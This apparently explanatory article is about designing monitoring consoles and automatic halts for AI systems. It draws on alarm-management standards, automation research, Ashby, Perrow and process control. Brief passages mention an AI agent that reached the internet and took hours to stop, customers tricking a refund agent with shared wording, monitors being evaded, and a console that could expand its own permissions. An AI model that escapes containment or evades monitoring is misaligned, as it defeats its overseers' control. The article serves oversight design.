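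This works partly because whether someone clicks on an advert soon shows if the prediction was right. When a chatbot gives bad medical advice, there is no such signal, and the person may even thank it. A fixed limit depends on the quality of the figure it is applied to, so automatic rollback suits systems with a quick and trustworthy measure of failure. Robots need different measures. *Governed Capability Evolution* contrasts limits on figures from individual web requests with signs that a robot's behaviour has drifted or that it recovers less well from faults.

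The refund agent's payment records provide a good measure. The shop could have the payment service hold all further refunds and call the payments manager when the average of the last 20 refunds exceeds €60. If normal refunds are €30 and wrong ones €140, the sixth wrong refund would trigger the hold after about nine minutes, compared with 30 minutes for detection in the original example. A legitimate refund of €700 would also trigger the hold, and the manager would then release the held payments with an apology.

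The shop also needs a rule for missing data, because if the payment records stop arriving, the average stays at its last value and the indicator stays green. Meta's checks can include such a rule. For a tool that pays out money, the safest rule is probably to treat missing data as a failed check.

### How many alarms one person can handle

Chemical plants and refineries have struggled for decades with too many control-room alarms. Two documents guide their practice: ISA-18.2, an American standard, and EEMUA 191, a guide from a British-based association of equipment users.

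ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) repeats the standard's definition of an alarm as a signal to the operator of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". A signal that needs no response belongs in a log or a report. Knight Capital's 97 unread emails were not alarms by this definition, but one of them should have been sent as an alarm.

IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects the numerical limits from both documents.

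| Measure for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Time spent in an alarm flood | Less than 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Alarms that have stayed on for a long time, such as a day | Fewer than 5 | More than 20 |

The average is low because the guidance allows the operator about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the process begin to recover before the next alarm. An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five. Chemical Engineering, a trade magazine, says operators can perhaps keep up with ten simple alarms in ten minutes for a short time, but are likely to miss important ones during a flood.

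The monitor with 1,009 alerts a day produces seven every ten minutes. Meeting the target would take seven people on duty around the clock, or 21 eight-hour shifts a day. Most of those people would work a whole shift without seeing a real case, and staff who see mostly false alarms soon stop investigating them. Adding the second check reduces the total to about 18 alerts a day, which one person on duty could manage.

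The limits come from large plants with central control rooms, and the IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to adjust them. Someone might dismiss an obviously harmless chat in 30 seconds but need an hour to follow an agent through 400 steps. An AI operator should time some real reviews and base its limit on them. The Centre also took its EEMUA figures from the third edition of *Alarm Systems*, and EEMUA published the fourth in 2024.

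Priorities help when several alarms arrive together. The recommended mix is about 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high. If half the alarms are marked high, either the plant is very dangerous or someone has set the priorities badly, and in both cases the operator can no longer use the label to decide where to look first. The shop might reserve "high" for money wrongly leaving its account and use "low" for a slow reply.

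Teams can reduce false alarms without loosening every limit. Meta cut the false-positive rate of its release checks from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year. Software compared each check's verdict with later events, such as whether engineers released the same change again after a rollback, and showed owners which of their checks were unreliable. Owners could then test a revised check on the previous 30 days of data to see which past incidents it would have caught and which false alarms it would have raised. Two senior engineers who reviewed 500 failed checks broadly confirmed the improvement. With software releases, it usually becomes clear within days whether a check was right. A team that monitors for dangerous sessions would have to judge more of the results by hand.

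### From alert to action

Ziosi and colleagues class monitoring as a means of detection and escalation, which reduces harm only if its signals lead to a suitable and timely response, such as human review, restricted access or a rollback. When an AI agent reached the internet in September 2026, OpenAI had an alert within 15 minutes but still needed hours to stop it (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). Reports from outside often get no response, and Ziosi and colleagues cite evidence that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents produce a visible one.

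Each alarm on a console should therefore come with an action, a person and a deadline. IT Brief UK describes an OpenAI monitor for coding agents whose alerts to staff gave each suspicious session a category and a severity level. Such labels are useful if staff have already agreed what to do about each one. For the shop's average-refund alarm, the instructions might read "hold payments, call the payments manager, and take the agent offline if nobody has explained the rise within 15 minutes".

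Alarms also go out of date. ISA warns that a good alarm system can deteriorate as sensors and conditions change, and Meta found the same with its checks. Ziosi and colleagues expect AI monitors to deteriorate too, as users and models adapt to each other. Missed cases are harder to count than false alarms, because a monitor that has stopped working produces no alarms, as does a working one when nothing is wrong.

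The only way to find out is to plant sessions known to be bad and count how many the monitor flags. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current traffic. With only 20 planted sessions, a monitor that catches 18 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Planting a few dozen new ones each month, some written by people trying to get past the monitor, would give the operator a much better idea of whether the 90% still holds.

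## How much should the console do by itself?

When an alarm goes off, the operator or the console has to work out what happened, choose a response and carry it out. The console can leave all of this to the operator, or it can do everything itself, for example by restoring version 14 of the refund agent in the middle of the night and logging the change for staff to read the next morning. Most useful arrangements are somewhere in between, and they can automate some parts of the work more than others.

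### Four functions with separate settings

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can do into four functions: gathering data, analysing them, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can have its own level of automation, and the model is meant to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far.

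| Function | Little automation | Some automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | The operator opens sessions and looks up payments | The console collects the figures the operator asks for | The console collects everything and shows only what it ranks as important |
| Analysing data | The operator compares today's refunds with last week's | The console marks figures outside their limits | The console names a probable cause, such as version 15 |
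| Choosing an action | The operator decides unaided | The console recommends an action for approval | The console chooses |
| Carrying it out | The operator logs in to the payment service and withdraws the agent's permission | The operator presses one button | The software withdraws the permission without a button |

The model uses a ten-step scale for automating the choice of action. At the lowest step the machine gives no help, and at the highest it acts and ignores people. Two steps near the middle matter a great deal for a console. On the lower one, the machine carries out its suggestion only if a person approves. On the next, it goes ahead unless a person objects within a set time.

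Letting the console act unless the operator objects works well for stopping things at night. If the console announces that it will suspend refunds in five minutes and the operator is asleep, refunds stop. This would be a bad way to restart the agent, because a sleeping operator would count as having agreed.

A person who approves every action may still have less control than it seems. If the console wrongly attributes the high refunds to a product recall, the operator has no reason to stop the agent. If it ranks the average refund as unimportant, the operator may never see it. The last two functions depend on the first two, so a shop that automates analysis should make it easy for the operator to open the original payment records. Parasuraman and colleagues also stress that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and researchers have measured this effect in experiments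 on operators.

Some specialists doubt that levels of automation are much use. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, draw on 20 years of simulator studies of complex process control and argue that the levels predict little about how people perform there. Several airlines adopted a rigid ladder of levels for their pilots and later dropped it. Pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on and off separately, so the combinations don't form a ladder. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

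This is a good reason to avoid labelling a whole console "Level 3". A specification such as "may pause one session for up to ten minutes" gives the staff much more information. The four functions are still a convenient checklist for writing the specification, but the shop has to look at the process the console supervises to decide how high to set each one.

### What complexity demands

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. His book *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) uses a game played on a table of letters to derive a limit on what any controller can do. One player chooses a row, which represents a disturbance. The other player sees the row and chooses a column, which represents a response. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome. The second player wants as few different outcomes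 as possible, because a well-controlled process stays the same whatever disturbs it.

Ashby adds the condition that no letter appears twice in the same column, so no response gives the same result against two different disturbances.

Suppose there are nine rows and three columns. With luck, the second player can get the same letter in the first three rows by using a different column each time. In the fourth row the player has to reuse a column, where that letter can't appear again, so a second outcome is unavoidable. A third becomes unavoidable in the seventh row. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety.

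Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* writes it as:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V is variety on a logarithmic scale, E the outcomes, D the disturbances and R the responses. K is buffering, meaning whatever absorbs disturbances without any particular response. With no buffering, the game above gives log₂ 9 − log₂ 3 = log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58, which corresponds to three outcomes.

According to Principia Cybernetica Web, a controller does not always need at least as many responses as there are disturbances. People often quote the law that way, but that version leaves out K. A bacterium looking for food can only increase or decrease how often it moves at random, yet it copes with a complicated environment.

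Ashby's law limits what a risk console can repair, but not what it can stop. If the refund agent can go wrong in 40 ways that each need their own repair, and the console has only four automatic repairs, there will be at least ten different results across those faults. At most one of them is a refund desk that works properly. This limit assumes that any single response leads to a different result for each fault. Taking the agent offline always has the same result, which is that no refunds go out, so the console can do it without diagnosing the fault.

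Ashby describes a similar contrast between a tortoise and a fencer without armour. The tortoise's shell blocks many kinds of blows and bites without any information about them, while the fencer has to watch the opponent and parry each thrust differently. A kill switch is like the shell, and an automatic repair is like the fencer. However, taking an agent offline also stops it from paying correct refunds.

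Complexity also makes faults harder to recognise. Three red-or-green indicators can show only eight patterns, so many of 40 possible faults would look the same. A limit on one figure also ignores its context. A €90 refund is normal for a coat and far too high for a pair of socks, but both are below a €100 limit. The shop could set a separate limit for each combination of product type, return reason and delivery country, but with 30 product types, five reasons and four countries it would need 600 limits, and staff would have to revise them whenever prices changed.

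A model that learns the expected refund for each combination could do this more easily. *Continuous Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems of Systems* (2025) compares fixed if–then rules, limits on performance figures, and a learning agent as ways of controlling a system's response to trouble. The learning agent can find complicated patterns and act before a limit is crossed, but it takes more work to build and its decisions are harder to explain. The analysis that a complex process needs is therefore also the hardest for an operator to check, which is a reason to be careful about letting the agent act on its own conclusions.

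### Tight coupling and the need for speed

Counting possible faults doesn't show how small ones combine. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow distinguishes how a system's parts interact from how tightly they are coupled. In a linear system such as an assembly line, a failure in the middle won't interact unexpectedly with one near the end. Such interactions can happen in a complex system such as a chemical plant, which uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one.

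Coupling describes how much slack a system has. In a tightly coupled system, the steps must follow a fixed order without delay, so a failure spreads before anyone can isolate it. A dam is tightly coupled even though it is linear, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision.

Perrow developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, in which over half of the reactor core melted. The accident came from four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Staff could easily have handled any one of them alone, but nobody had foreseen how they would interact. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training. Someone who arrived about two hours into the accident realised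 what was wrong.

A console is a safety device that adds its own interactions to the system. For example, if it halted an agent holding a lock on the order database, other programs that need the locked data would have to wait. Perrow mentions research by Scott Sagan suggesting that extra safety devices may do more harm than good. A rival school, High Reliability Theory, puts more faith in training and learning from experience. Under either view, the shop should test how the console's actions affect the rest of its software.

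Perrow also describes a dilemma that applies to consoles. Tight coupling requires central decisions, because things happen fast and only the top of the organisation sees the whole system. But complex interactions require local decisions, because only the people close to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small failures. Perrow found no clear solution short of redesigning the system. In a console, the conflict is between software that can act fast enough and people who may understand the situation better.

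### What stability permits

Factories have used statistical process control since the 1920s to tell a real change in production from ordinary variation. Engineers record a figure while the process is running well, calculate its standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies by chance, and set limits on either side of the average, usually three standard deviations away. A result outside the limits is unlikely to be due to chance, so someone investigates.

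Suppose an AI service handles 50,000 requests an hour and normally fails on 0.1% of them. The upper limit for the number of faults is:

np + 3√(np(1 − p))

Here n is 50,000 and p is 0.001. The service should have about 50 faults an hour, with a standard deviation of about seven, so the limit is about 71. An hour with 60 faults is unremarkable. Chance alone would push the count above 71 about once every 500 hours, or once every three weeks.

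If a bad update doubles the fault rate to 0.2%, there will be about 100 faults an hour, and the console will almost certainly raise the alarm within the first hour. With a process this stable, the shop could reasonably let the alarm trigger a rollback.

Suppose the normal rate varies between 0.1% and 0.2%, perhaps because students use the service and ask harder questions before exams. In the weeks when it reaches 0.2%, there are again about 100 faults an hour and the alarm sounds constantly, although nothing has broken. The count is the same as after the bad update, so the console can't distinguish the two situations. If it rolled the model back at every alarm, it would keep replacing a good version.

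Staff could recalculate the limit for a rate of 0.2%, which would raise it to about 130. The false alarms would mostly stop, but in a quiet week an update could double the faults from 50 to 100 without setting off the alarm. The fault rate in such a week would have to almost triple to set it off reliably.

Another option is to let the limit follow recent data. This helps with slow changes that are harmless, but it also hides harmful ones. If the fault rate rises by 2% a day, it doubles in 35 days. A console that compares each day with the day before would detect only about one extra fault an hour at first, and would never raise the alarm.

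A process can change a lot and still count as stable here, as long as staff can predict the changes from past data. If the service always has more faults at lunchtime, staff can give lunchtime its own limit. Miceli and colleagues plan something similar for the particle accelerators at Fermilab, an American physics laboratory, where alarm settings would depend on what the machine is doing.

The formula also assumes that faults occur independently. In a real service, one broken database can cause 200 failures in a minute, so hourly counts vary more than the formula predicts. A shop should compare the calculated limit with several weeks of its own records before letting the console act on that limit.

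### A rule for setting the console

Together, these arguments suggest that the console should help more with analysis when the process is more complex, because a person with a few fixed limits can't tell apart all the states of a complex process. They also suggest giving the console more freedom to act when the process is more stable, because an automatic action relies on a limit that someone set from past data.

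This rule is an inference from Ashby, Perrow and statistical process control. Published frameworks come close to parts of it. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025), which is about the teams that defend organisations against cyberattacks, gives a formula for how much autonomy an AI should have:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

A is autonomy, C is the complexity of the task, R is its risk and T is how much people trust the AI, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The two λs are weights. If both weights and trust are 0.5, a task with a complexity and risk of 0.2 each gets an autonomy of 0.9, while a task with 0.9 for both gets 0.55.

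Under the formula, too, a complex task calls for more caution about independent action. But the formula produces a single number for autonomy, so it can't assign more autonomy to analysis and less to action on the same task. It accounts for stability only if stability is part of the reason for trust. And if trust is complete, autonomy is always 1, however complex or dangerous the task. That seems unwise, since people can come to trust a system during a long quiet period that is a poor guide to the next period.

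*Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (2025) reviews several autonomy scales and finds that none explicitly includes complexity. It leaves the question for future research, but expects the system, its surroundings and its tasks to be more complex at higher levels of autonomy. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) counts uncertainty and change in the environment as a kind of complexity. For a console, it is better to separate complexity from uncertainty and change, because a complicated but stable process needs different settings from a simple one that keeps changing.

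The rule fits some systems that companies already run. Meta's advertising models are complex, but clicks give a quick and reliable measure of failure, so Meta lets software reverse some changes to the models. At OpenAI, where research jobs are complex and keep changing, software can pause a single job, while people decide when broader work resumes.

Stripe and Meta let machines reverse faulty releases even though their software changes constantly. This seems to contradict the rule, but part of the explanation is that only the measure has to be stable. Meta compares the old and new versions side by side, which can give a stable measure even while the software is changing. The comparison works only while both versions are running, and it won't detect a fault they share.

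The rule also leaves out the consequences of a wrong action. An insulin pump's software may have few states, and a patient's needs may be fairly predictable, but switching off the insulin because of a false alarm could be as harmful as a real fault. Parasuraman and colleagues say designers should weigh how serious an action's consequences could be. A console should act alone only if the process is stable enough to justify the alarm and the action is safe even when the alarm is wrong.

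### Four kinds of process

Under the rule, the setting depends on both complexity and stability. The recommendations in the table follow from the argument above, but nobody has compared them in a trial.

| Process | Example | Help with analysis | What the console does alone | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple and stable | A model that reads postcodes on letters | A few fixed limits | Sends letters to human sorters; rolls back a bad update | Investigating the cause; approving the next version |
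| Complex and stable | A model that controls cooling in a large data centre | A model that predicts readings from many sensors together | Returns control to ordinary thermostats when conditions leave the tested range | Changing the range; putting the model back in control |
| Simple and unstable | A spam filter for comments on a news site | A chart and a sample of recent comments | Holds doubtful comments for review | Changing limits; rolling back |
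| Complex and unstable | Coding agents that change a company's software | A monitoring model that reads whole sessions and explains its alerts | Pauses one session; keeps its code out of the main software | Withdrawing the model; rolling back; resuming after a serious alert |

The console can have the most freedom to act on the postcode reader, because handwriting changes slowly and only a few things can happen to a letter. If the share of unreadable letters doubles after an update, the update is probably the cause. A mistaken rollback does the sorting office very little harm, since the earlier version can read most letters too.

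Pumps, fans and chillers in the data centre all affect each other, so no single temperature shows whether the cooling is working properly. But the physics stays the same, and the weather and server load follow patterns that staff have seen before, so the console can act alone inside a well-tested range. If it stops the cooling model, it has to hand over to something that keeps the cold air moving, or the servers will overheat. The handover has to be automatic because the building may not stay cool for long. A record heatwave or a new kind of server creates conditions that the data doesn't cover, and then engineers should decide.

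The spam filter is easy to understand but hard to predict. If it suddenly blocks three times as many comments, it may be faulty, or spammers may have launched a new campaign. Rolling back would be right in the first case but would let the spam through in the second. Holding the comments gives an editor time to read 20 of them, which is usually enough to tell the cause, so a more powerful analysis program wouldn't add much.

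With coding agents, the console should do the most analysis and have the least freedom to act by itself. Each session may involve a new task and hundreds of steps, and a new model may change what normal work looks like every few months. A limit on the number of deleted files would stop a legitimate clean-up and miss an agent that changes one important password. The monitoring model can detect more than such a limit can, but it may never have processed this kind of session. Its explanation should therefore identify the steps that caused the alert, so the person reviewing the pause can check them.

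A process can also move from one row to another. The refund desk is simple and fairly stable for most of the year, so the shop might allow automatic rollback then. During the January sales, the average refund fluctuates, and the shop should leave rollback to the payments manager. Holding doubtful payments does little harm, so the console can keep doing that by itself.

In adaptive automation, the amount of automation changes while a system is running. O'Hara and Higgins, in a research letter for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describe changes triggered by conditions such as poor performance or high operator workload. Automating more when the operator is busy could be a problem for a risk console, because operators are often busiest when the process is behaving strangely, which is when automatic actions are least reliable. The console could safely take over more of the data gathering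 at such times, but it shouldn't also gain permission to make broader stops.

### When people are too slow

The strongest objection to the rule is that an unstable process may also be too fast for people to keep up with, and the rule would give the console little freedom in those cases. If 20 agents each make five tool calls a second and a person needs three minutes to understand an alert, the agents will have made 18,000 calls by then. Control systems in physics can be far faster. Miceli and colleagues plan to put any control loop that must respond in under ten microseconds on equipment beside the accelerator, because a central computer would be too slow.

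So the console needs some freedom to act even when its alarms are often wrong. It should make narrow, reversible halts by itself and leave broad or lasting actions to people. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) includes a similar idea in its five-step scale for company computer systems. At the fourth step, called conditional autonomy, software makes its own decisions only within reversible limits set in advance, while a person supervises.

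A little arithmetic shows why this works. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, h the harm that acting at once would prevent, and c the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting at once is worthwhile, on average, when:

p > c ÷ (c + h)

Suppose waiting for a person would cost €2,000 if the alarm is real, and pausing one innocent session costs €10. The console should then pause the session if the chance that the alarm is real is above about 0.5%. If taking the whole service offline costs €500, the chance has to be above 20% to justify a shutdown. In an unstable process, perhaps one alarm in 20 is real, so the console should pause the session but leave the service running.

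This calculation assumes that the pause stops the harm. If all 20 agents have the fault, pausing one prevents only a small part of the harm. The console could pause each agent as it raises an alarm, but many narrow halts add up to a broad one that nobody has approved. It should therefore call a person when it has paused, say, a tenth of all sessions within an hour. If nobody answers, the veto arrangement is a sensible default: the console halts the rest after a few minutes unless someone objects.

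Resuming a halted agent may not undo the effects of the halt. An agent that pauses halfway through moving a customer's records can leave them split between two databases, and other programs may act on the incomplete set. In a tightly coupled process, the delay itself does damage, even if the agent later resumes from the same place. Staff need to find out which jobs have safe stopping points, and the console should wait for the next one if the wait is short enough.

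Some cases still call for a broad automatic stop. Pausing one customer's orders at a time would hardly have helped Knight Capital. Emergency shutdown systems in chemical plants stop a whole unit without waiting for human approval.

These shutdowns work in unstable conditions because they don't rely on a prediction of normal behaviour. The pressure that a tank can withstand is the same on a busy day as on a quiet one. Some AI systems can have similar limits. The shop might decide never to pay more than €6,000 in refunds in an hour without a manager's approval. That limit is based on what the shop can afford to lose, so it stays valid when customers' behaviour changes. A trading firm can cap its total exposure in the same way, and a company can forbid a test agent to send anything to the internet.

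For a fast, unstable process, the console should pause individual jobs on weak evidence, a few fixed limits should trigger a broad stop, and people should decide everything else. If the process can do serious harm within seconds while staying below every fixed limit, these protections won't be enough, and the operator should slow it down or not run it.

### Fermilab's control-room plan

Fermilab's plan for its accelerators shows how a real organisation divides this work. Miceli and colleagues published it in March 2026, after workshops and interviews with the laboratory's scientists, engineers and operators. The plan sets out requirements for a control system that has yet to be built, so it is evidence of what experienced people want but not of how well the design works.

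The present control system manages more than 500,000 devices, settings and readings, some of them on equipment more than 50 years old. Most of its automation is at Level 1 or below on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 needs the least human involvement. At Level 0, a person changes a setting directly, such as the current in a magnet. Level 1 includes scripts that aim for a chosen value and feedback controllers that measure an error and correct it. Level 2 programs search for better settings while the beam is running, but they have largely remained in development under experts' supervision.

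The laboratory already limits automatic action based on how stable conditions are. Its controllers adjust quickly and reliably while conditions stay within a range that experts have defined. When conditions drift outside that range, as they often do, an expert comes to the control room, measures the beam and works out new settings.

Its help with analysis hasn't kept up with the complexity. The usual way to detect trouble is still to set a warning limit and an alarm limit on individual readings. Miceli and colleagues want methods that can recognise related shifts across many readings at once. They expect AI to be most useful at first for diagnosing problems with supporting equipment, such as cooling, vacuum and power, and for predicting when it will need maintenance. The rule suggests this order for a complex process that drifts, with better analysis first and more automatic control later.

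The planned console would show how each model is performing and which version is running. Operators could pause and resume a model, and some models might also be able to retrain automatically. For more advanced models, staff could configure the level of autonomy, and the control system would record every command. This is close to the idea of a separate setting for each process, although the plan doesn't include guidance on how to choose the level or when to lower it.

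The plan recommends watching for automations that affect each other and not running them at the same time, a safeguard that many consoles lack. Two controllers that each work well can still interfere with each other when they adjust the same beam, for example if one corrects a change that the other has just made. Similarly, an AI company could have a console that halts suspicious agents and a separate program that restarts failed ones. If that program treats each halt as a failure, it will restart every agent that the console stops.

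### Raising the level gradually

A different approach sets the level of automation according to the organisation's capability. Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues (2026) based the framework in *AI Application Operations* on interviews, workshops and surveys with Swedish companies, public agencies and research institutes, including Volvo and the Swedish Transport Administration. They describe responses to monitoring that range from manual review to fully automatic correction, and often prefer a mixture in which software detects a problem and a person judges it.

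Under the framework, organisations should automate more only when they have a demonstrated need and the skills to manage the automation. If software retrains or rolls back a model and nobody owns that decision, it is hard to find out who was responsible and why the change happened, and people may lose confidence in the system. The framework therefore recommends written instructions for each kind of response, a named owner, and a log that connects every action to the signal that caused it.

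This is a useful addition to the rule, because a stable process doesn't help much if the staff can't maintain its limits, though even skilled staff can't make an unstable process predictable. One of the framework's examples of full automation is dangerous for this reason. When the data drift past a set limit, the system retrains the model and puts the new version into service. If the drift came from customers sharing wording that tricks the refund agent, retraining on those conversations could teach the agent to pay them. A person should approve retraining, because it is a lasting change made when the past is no longer a good guide. Another example, moving requests to a backup model when replies become too slow, is much safer because the delay is easy to measure and the switch is easy to undo.

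*Self-Healing by design* (2026), a paper on computer systems that recover from attacks by themselves, recommends matching autonomy to how much risk the owner accepts, and possibly to how healthy the system is at the time. An organisation may begin with low autonomy for particular tasks and raise it as the system gets better at assessing its situation. Developers should define the thresholds for each level while designing the system.

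The shop needs evidence before it lets the console do more by itself. It can get this by having the console recommend actions for a few months without carrying them out, and recording what the operator does each time. Staff can then sort the incidents by complexity. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* defines an agent's autonomy level as the highest task complexity at which its success rate is above a chosen target, and the same calculation works for a console. Suppose the console recommends the right action in 97% of incidents with one cause, 88% of those with two and 55% of those with three. If the target is 95%, the console may act alone only on incidents with a single cause, and only if it can recognise them reliably.

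Those percentages describe only the months when staff collected them. After a new model, a new payment tool or a change in the returns policy, the console should go back to only making recommendations until staff have checked it again. Software can make this change automatically because it only reduces what the console can do by itself. Raising the level again should require a named person's approval, because a faulty console might otherwise expand its own permissions.

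## What happens to operators as the console does more?

Suppose the shop's console passes its trial months and starts to handle ordinary faults by itself. The operator used to read sessions and stop something most weeks. Now the console alerts the operator about six times a year, only for faults it can't handle. The operator therefore gets only the hardest cases and rarely practises on easy ones.

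*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in process plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave people the tasks they can't. Operators then have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and automation makes them worse at both.

The skills needed to take over from an automated system fade without practice. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new setting with a few adjustments, but one who is out of practice overshoots, corrects, and then can't tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from the last correction. Operators also forget what they know about the process if they don't use it. Taking over also requires knowing what the process has been doing that day, and operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it. An operator woken by a console alert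 at three in the morning hasn't had that time to prepare.

Monitoring also fails because people lose attention. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them to problems, and somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, since people can copy a number without taking it in.

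An automatic controller can also hide a slow failure by compensating for it until it no longer can. A risk console could do the same if it paused and resumed a few more sessions each week and each pause looked routine. The console should therefore show the operator how often it has acted as well as what it did.

Bainbridge also worried that later supervisors of automated plants would never have run them by hand, as the first supervisors had. The shop could likewise replace a console operator who spent years paying refunds with one who knows only the console. The paper argues from earlier research and reports no new experiment.

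### Experiments in which the automation fails

Researchers can test part of this by letting a machine help people for a while and then making it fail. In a 1995 experiment, people did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice by applying specialists' rules. When the program failed, people with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide what to do. The amount of control people kept while the program was working strongly affected how much of that grasp they lost. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

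Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarise their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 such experiments. For each experiment, they ranked the versions of the system from least to most automated and correlated that ranking with the results. A correlation of +1 means that a measure rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means that it fell every time.

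| Measure | Average correlation with more automation | What happened as automation increased |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 | Better |
| Workload, as people rated it | −0.24 | Slightly lighter |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 | Poorer |
| Performance by hand after a failure | −0.34 | Worse |

This pattern is called the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The method uses only ranks, so it shows the direction of each change but not its size, and a two-second fall in reaction time could count the same as a crash.

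The losses grew when automation moved from analysing the situation to choosing what to do about it (the second and third of the four functions in the previous section). In the six experiments that included this step, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. The likely reason is that people no longer have to keep track of what is going on when they only watch the machine choose. This explanation is sensible, but the −0.90 is weak evidence for it because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure.

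Some of the experiments found no such drawback. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested 30 people on simulated failures at several levels of automation. How well they recovered was almost unrelated to the level, and they had better situation awareness when the machine did more.

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments, so professionals might do better. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear operators in a full power plant simulator. The crews' awareness rose with the level of automation, and they handled failures about equally well at every level.

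Wickens and colleagues conceded that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex workplaces, but they disputed that the simulator study was a fair test. The simulated failure was a stuck valve, and the computerised procedures helping the crews kept working. The awareness test measured whether crews knew which readings mattered, and a crew can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The study also had only eight crews in each condition, and the crews' own ratings suggested that more automation left them further out of the loop. Wickens and colleagues say the question is still open.

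Both sides may be right about risk consoles, because they studied different failures. If version 15 overpays and the console correctly traces the fault, the operator is in the same position as the nuclear crews, and more automation probably helps. If the console wrongly attributes the overpayments to a product recall, the automation itself has failed, and an operator who has relied on it for a year may take a long time to find out.

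### Agreeing with the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, instead of looking for independent evidence. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is a controlled study of a similar tendency with a coding agent. The researchers gave 36 people six small programming tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a fault that the automatic checks caught, and in the remaining two it had a fault that the checks missed. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

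Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults with available results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault, compared with 5.8 where they missed it, and spent more of that time without typing, presumably reading and thinking. A manager therefore can't judge how well operators check by how confident they are or how much they click.

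Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. If this holds for consoles, the shop should choose operators who know refunds well over those who have used many AI tools.

The study has no group that reviewed code without an agent, so it can't show how many of these faults people would have missed in a colleague's work, but it does show how persuasive a passed check is. A green indicator on a console could easily have the same effect, so an operator who sees one may not open the payment records.

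### What monitoring staff wanted in 2022

Before agents became common, most monitoring software tracked models that scored loans, detected fraud or recommended products. *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring* (Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi, 2022) reports interviews with 13 people who built or needed such software. One said they would be angry if someone woke them at midnight over drift that turned out not to exist. Another wanted a system that didn't cause alert fatigue. Ordinary variation was part of the trouble. An app that people use more at weekends shows "drift" every Saturday, and the interviewees had no reliable way to distinguish this from a real problem.

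They also wanted the software to advise people rather than retrain a model by itself. They valued making the decision themselves, and they saw a risk that a retrained model would not work as intended, so someone had to check it.

The interviews are now mostly of historical interest. The sample was small, and Shergadwala worked for Fiddler AI, which sells monitoring software. The objection to automatic retraining still holds, but a general preference for consoles that advise rather than act doesn't suit agents that act quickly.

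### Approving an agent's actions all day

Many agents now ask for permission before each risky step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if one in a hundred were dangerous.

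Anthropic's test with dangerous commands is more informative. Hyrax, a software company's blog, reports that the testers blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%). A classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and dangerous, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it sells the product and published the comparison when it made the classifier the default on several plans, but the gap is still very large.

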